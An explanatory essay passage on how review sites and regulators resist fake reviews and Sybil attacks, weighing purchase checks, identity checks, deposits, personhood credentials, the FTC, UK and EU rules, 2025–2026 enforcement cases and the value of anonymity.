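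A forecaster who is repeatedly right against the crowd gains weight once the answers are known. But when the answers stay unknown, rules that reward agreement can give people less weight because they know something others don't. For example, wheelchair users who find the lifts too narrow will disagree with most guests at one hotel after another, and a method like Dawid and Skene's could rate them as unreliable.

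Some methods allow for such differences. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a way to limit the harm each malicious user can do when people decide whom to deal with. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. A simpler option would be for a review site to show wheelchair users' ratings separately, though a rating based on so few reviews would be easier to fake.

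## Controlling who may contribute, and penalties for fakes

Weighting opinions by reputation works poorly if an operator can abandon a distrusted account and open another. A site can respond by making every account or opinion cost something, or by admitting each person only once. Governments can also penalize fakes, but penalties deter only people who have something to lose and whom the authorities can find.

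### Why one actor can pass as many

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about computer networks, but its argument applies to any site that can't see its contributors. Two strangers can show directly that they are different people only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. A site might therefore set each account a task that uses up a limited resource, such as computing power. But an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants.

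The tasks also have to run at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can finish one task before starting the next and reuse the same resource for any number of accounts. Requiring members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If ten members have to vouch, an attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concludes that a large system needs a trusted authority to identify its participants, because without one, participants would need nearly equal resources and the checks would have to be perfectly coordinated.

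Writing used to be a crude resource test because it took time. At ten minutes per review, one person working eight hours a day would need more than a hundred days to write 5,000 reviews. At the prices given earlier, a language model can write that many for about a dollar. The text no longer shows that anyone spent time on each opinion, so the site has to check for another scarce resource.

Many sites already use phone companies as an unofficial authority on identity. Douceur warns that someone else's unrelated decision can remove this kind of protection. A phone verification costs almost fifty times as much in Japan as in Britain, so a review site's security partly depends on how each country sells SIM cards.

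### Proof of purchase

Meng and colleagues argue that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they can reliably check that reviewers made a purchase. Such checks stop an operator who has only accounts and a language model. The Trustpilot data fit this argument, as ratings in verified reviews hardly changed after new models came out.

Purchase checks are weaker against sellers who praise themselves than against rivals who post fake complaints, because the sellers get the purchase price back, minus the marketplace's commission. Suppose a phone case sells for $15, costs $3 to make and $4 to send, and the commission is $2.25. A seller who refunds a recruited buyer loses only those three costs, a total of $9.25. A rival who buys the case to complain about it pays the full $15, and some of that is profit for the target.

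But if the rival can return the case for a refund, the complaint costs little more than postage. The site could ignore reviews of returned products, but honest customers who received something broken are especially likely to return it.

Recruited buyers passed Amazon's purchase checks, and Osborne reports that brokers have kept up with platforms' efforts to detect them. Sellers can also avoid extra purchases through "review hijacking", reusing one product's reviews to sell another.

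A purchase also does not prove that the customer has tried the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the review platform Sitejabber of inflating ratings and review counts by falsely presenting reviews as coming from customers who had experienced the product or service.

Accepting reviews only from verified buyers excludes people who received the product as a gift, shared a hotel room that someone else booked, or paid a restaurant in cash. It can also exclude people whose complaint is that the business refused to serve them.

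### Identity disclosed only to the site

Seeking Alpha requires writers who use pen names to identify themselves to the site. This makes it harder for a banned writer to return under another name, as some writers of pseudonymous attack articles seem to have done.

An identity check does little against hired people. The recruited Amazon reviewers were real customers, so most could have passed one. An operator could also rent accounts from people who have passed the check and post under their real names.

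An identity check excludes people without accepted documents and deters those who don't trust the site with their names. A hotel cleaner who wants to report unsafe rooms may reasonably worry that a data leak or a court order would reveal their name, even if the site never publishes it.

### Deposits

A site could instead hold $20 from each reviewer and keep it if the review turns out to be fake. If the site removes half of all fakes, an attacker who wants 80 to stay up has to post 160 and loses $1,600. If it removes only a tenth, the attacker posts 89 and loses about $180. Because the penalty depends on detection, a deposit does least to deter the well-disguised fakes that language models make easier to write.

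Honest reviewers also lose their $20 deposits when the site removes their reviews by mistake. If it wrongly removes 2 per cent of honest reviews, the average loss is 40 cents a review. That is small, but reviewers are unpaid, and some can't spare $20 even temporarily.

If the site returns deposits after a month, an attacker can reuse the same $20 to open a new account every month, which is the problem Douceur describes. Holding deposits for a year would force the attacker to tie up twelve times as much money to keep up that rate, but it would also put off more genuine contributors.

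Traders in a prediction market already put up money, and the outcome of the event determines who loses it. No such outcome shows whether a hotel review is fake, so if reviewers had to put up a $20 deposit, the site would have to judge who loses it. Businesses would then have an extra reason to report honest complaints as fake, because each successful report would cost a critic $20.

### Credentials that prove a person is unique

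A personhood credential would let users prove to a site that they are real people with no other account there, without revealing their identity. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) discuss the value of such tools in *Personhood credentials*, now that AI makes it harder to tell who is real online.

In one design, an issuer, such as a government office, checks a person once and certifies a secret number stored only on the person's phone. When the person joins a review site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a code. It also produces a cryptographic proof that the issuer certified the secret. The same person always gets the same code on that site, so the site can block a second account. Other sites receive different codes, which they can't link to the first.

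The issuer is the authority that Douceur's argument calls for. A corrupt issuer could invent any number of people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which may be costly. The authority also has to cancel lost and stolen identities. If a site accepts identities from five issuers that don't compare records, one person may be able to join five times.

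People could also rent out their credentials. If renting one costs $5 and the site removes half of the fakes, a campaign that wants 80 fakes to survive must rent 160 credentials, for $800. The same campaign costs about $19 with ordinary accounts. The rental price should rise as the site bans more accounts, because a banned person can't open another.

Permanent bans also make mistakes worse. If a site wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest reviews, someone who writes 20 honest reviews has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once. A lifetime ban after a single flag would eventually remove many of the most active honest reviewers. Requiring credentials would also exclude people who lack a suitable phone or the documents needed to get one issued.

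Metaculus, which runs separate tournaments for bots, could use a credential that proves an account holder is a person to keep undeclared bot accounts out of the human forecast. But the credential can't make opinions independent, because a thousand certified people who ask the same chatbot will still share its errors.

### What the law bans

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews and from paying for positive or negative ones. It also bans certain company insiders from writing reviews without clearly disclosing their connection. Other sections cover fake followers and some ways of suppressing complaints. The FTC dropped a proposed section on review hijacking before finishing the rule.

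The rule applies to false reviews, whether or not AI wrote them. A business that invents a customer breaks it, but a real guest can use a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint without doing so. According to FTC staff guidance, the rule also doesn't ban AI-generated avatars in marketing unless the underlying testimonials are fake or false.

Under the guidance, brokers are liable, but ordinary consumers are not, even if they accept money for a five-star review. The rule covers false claims about a reviewer's experience, but not insincere opinions. A recruit who used a phone case and pretends to love it therefore hasn't broken the rule, although the seller who paid for the five-star review has.

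| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | FTC rule, from October 2024 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, from April 2025 | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with review rules from May 2022 |
| Duty of sites that host reviews | No duty under the rule to investigate | Take reasonable and proportionate steps against fakes | Explain whether and how they check that reviewers are real customers |
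| Maximum penalty | $53,088 for each knowing violation | 10% of worldwide turnover | Set nationally; at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned for some cross-border cases |

The British Act bans people from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and from offering services that help others do so. A review is fake if it is presented as a person's genuine experience but isn't, so the ban covers AI-written reviews attributed to invented customers. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines without going to court. Osborne notes that the authority has launched several investigations into some of the largest companies.

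A 2023 British government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. Repeating the study would be a simple first test of the ban.

The EU directive bans false reviews too. It forbids sites from claiming that their reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce these rules.

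### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

American enforcement started slowly. By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of its rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims, but it also involved testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company.

On 22 December the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to describe how they would comply.

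In the same month the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, an AI writing company, from offering any service that generates reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but that the original complaint hadn't alleged that anyone published them. It also argues that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit, and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation.

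The lack of evidence that anyone had published the reviews seriously weakened the case. Banning one review generator would also achieve little, because any general chatbot can do the same job. But the decision means American enforcers will mostly have to target the businesses and brokers that use fakes.

In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, a Nevada company that sold supplements supposed to make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that automated accounts posing as real people had posted software-generated comments on its social media pages. The settlement included a $4 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because TruHeight and its owners couldn't pay the full amount. The FTC later made the order final.

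In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a network of local repair businesses but employed no technicians. The complaint accuses the company of posting fake five-star reviews for these invented businesses, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). The government is seeking civil penalties (Inside Privacy, *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*).

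### Sellers and brokers abroad

The maximum American penalty looks severe at $53,088 per fake review. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a White House budget office memo, left it at the 2025 level. At that rate, 80 fake reviews could cost a business about $4.2 million. If the reviews earn the business $10,000, even a 1-in-400 chance of paying the full penalty should deter it.

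But a business with only $50,000 can't lose more than that, so the chance would have to exceed one in five. A seller abroad whose money no American court can reach may lose nothing.

The case against the fashion retailer Shein shows that regulators can reach a large foreign company. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the Singapore-based company settled in November 2026 without admitting liability. The FTC had accused it of suppressing negative reviews. The other claims concerned delivery times, customer service and the origin of its cotton, so the $100 million wasn't only for suppressing reviews.

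Neither Shein nor any of the companies in the three earlier cases was a review broker. Shein sends about a million packages a day to the United States, according to CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026), so it would lose much more by ignoring the FTC than would a broker who runs a Facebook group from another country.

Osborne notes that many people in the trade operate outside Canada, and proposes making platforms responsible for penalising them. An online marketplace can suspend a foreign seller or push its products down the search results without asking a foreign court for help. Osborne also wants social media companies to check their advertisers more carefully and restrict searches for review groups.

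This approach depends on the platforms' incentives. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, though it has made no finding against the company. The British duty to take reasonable steps is therefore more promising than the American exemption, because a platform can't avoid the duty by blaming a broker abroad.

### The value of anonymity

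Identity checks can distort a rating even if they stop every fake. Suppose 80 of a hotel's 100 guests would give it five stars and 20 would give it one, for an average of 4.2. The site then asks for legal names, and a tenth of the satisfied guests and half of the dissatisfied ones don't post. The average rises to 4.51. Adding 64 fake five-star reviews to the original 100 would raise the average by the same amount.

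These dropout rates are invented, but critics usually have more to fear than people who praise a business. An employee may lose their job, and a customer may be sued. The FTC's rule helps by banning intimidation and unjustified legal threats against reviewers, but a critic may not want to rely on proving later that a business broke it.

Anonymity is most valuable when readers can check what someone says. If a whistleblower posts a document showing that a company has hidden its debts, investors can compare it with the company's filings without knowing who posted it. Nobody can check an anonymous one-star rating this way, and it influences readers because they assume it represents one more customer.

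A review site could therefore accept written complaints from anyone but count star ratings only from people who have shown that they are each a distinct person, preferably through a credential that hides their names. Anonymous complaints could still mislead readers and distort AI summaries, so the site should label them and keep them out of its summaries until someone has checked them.
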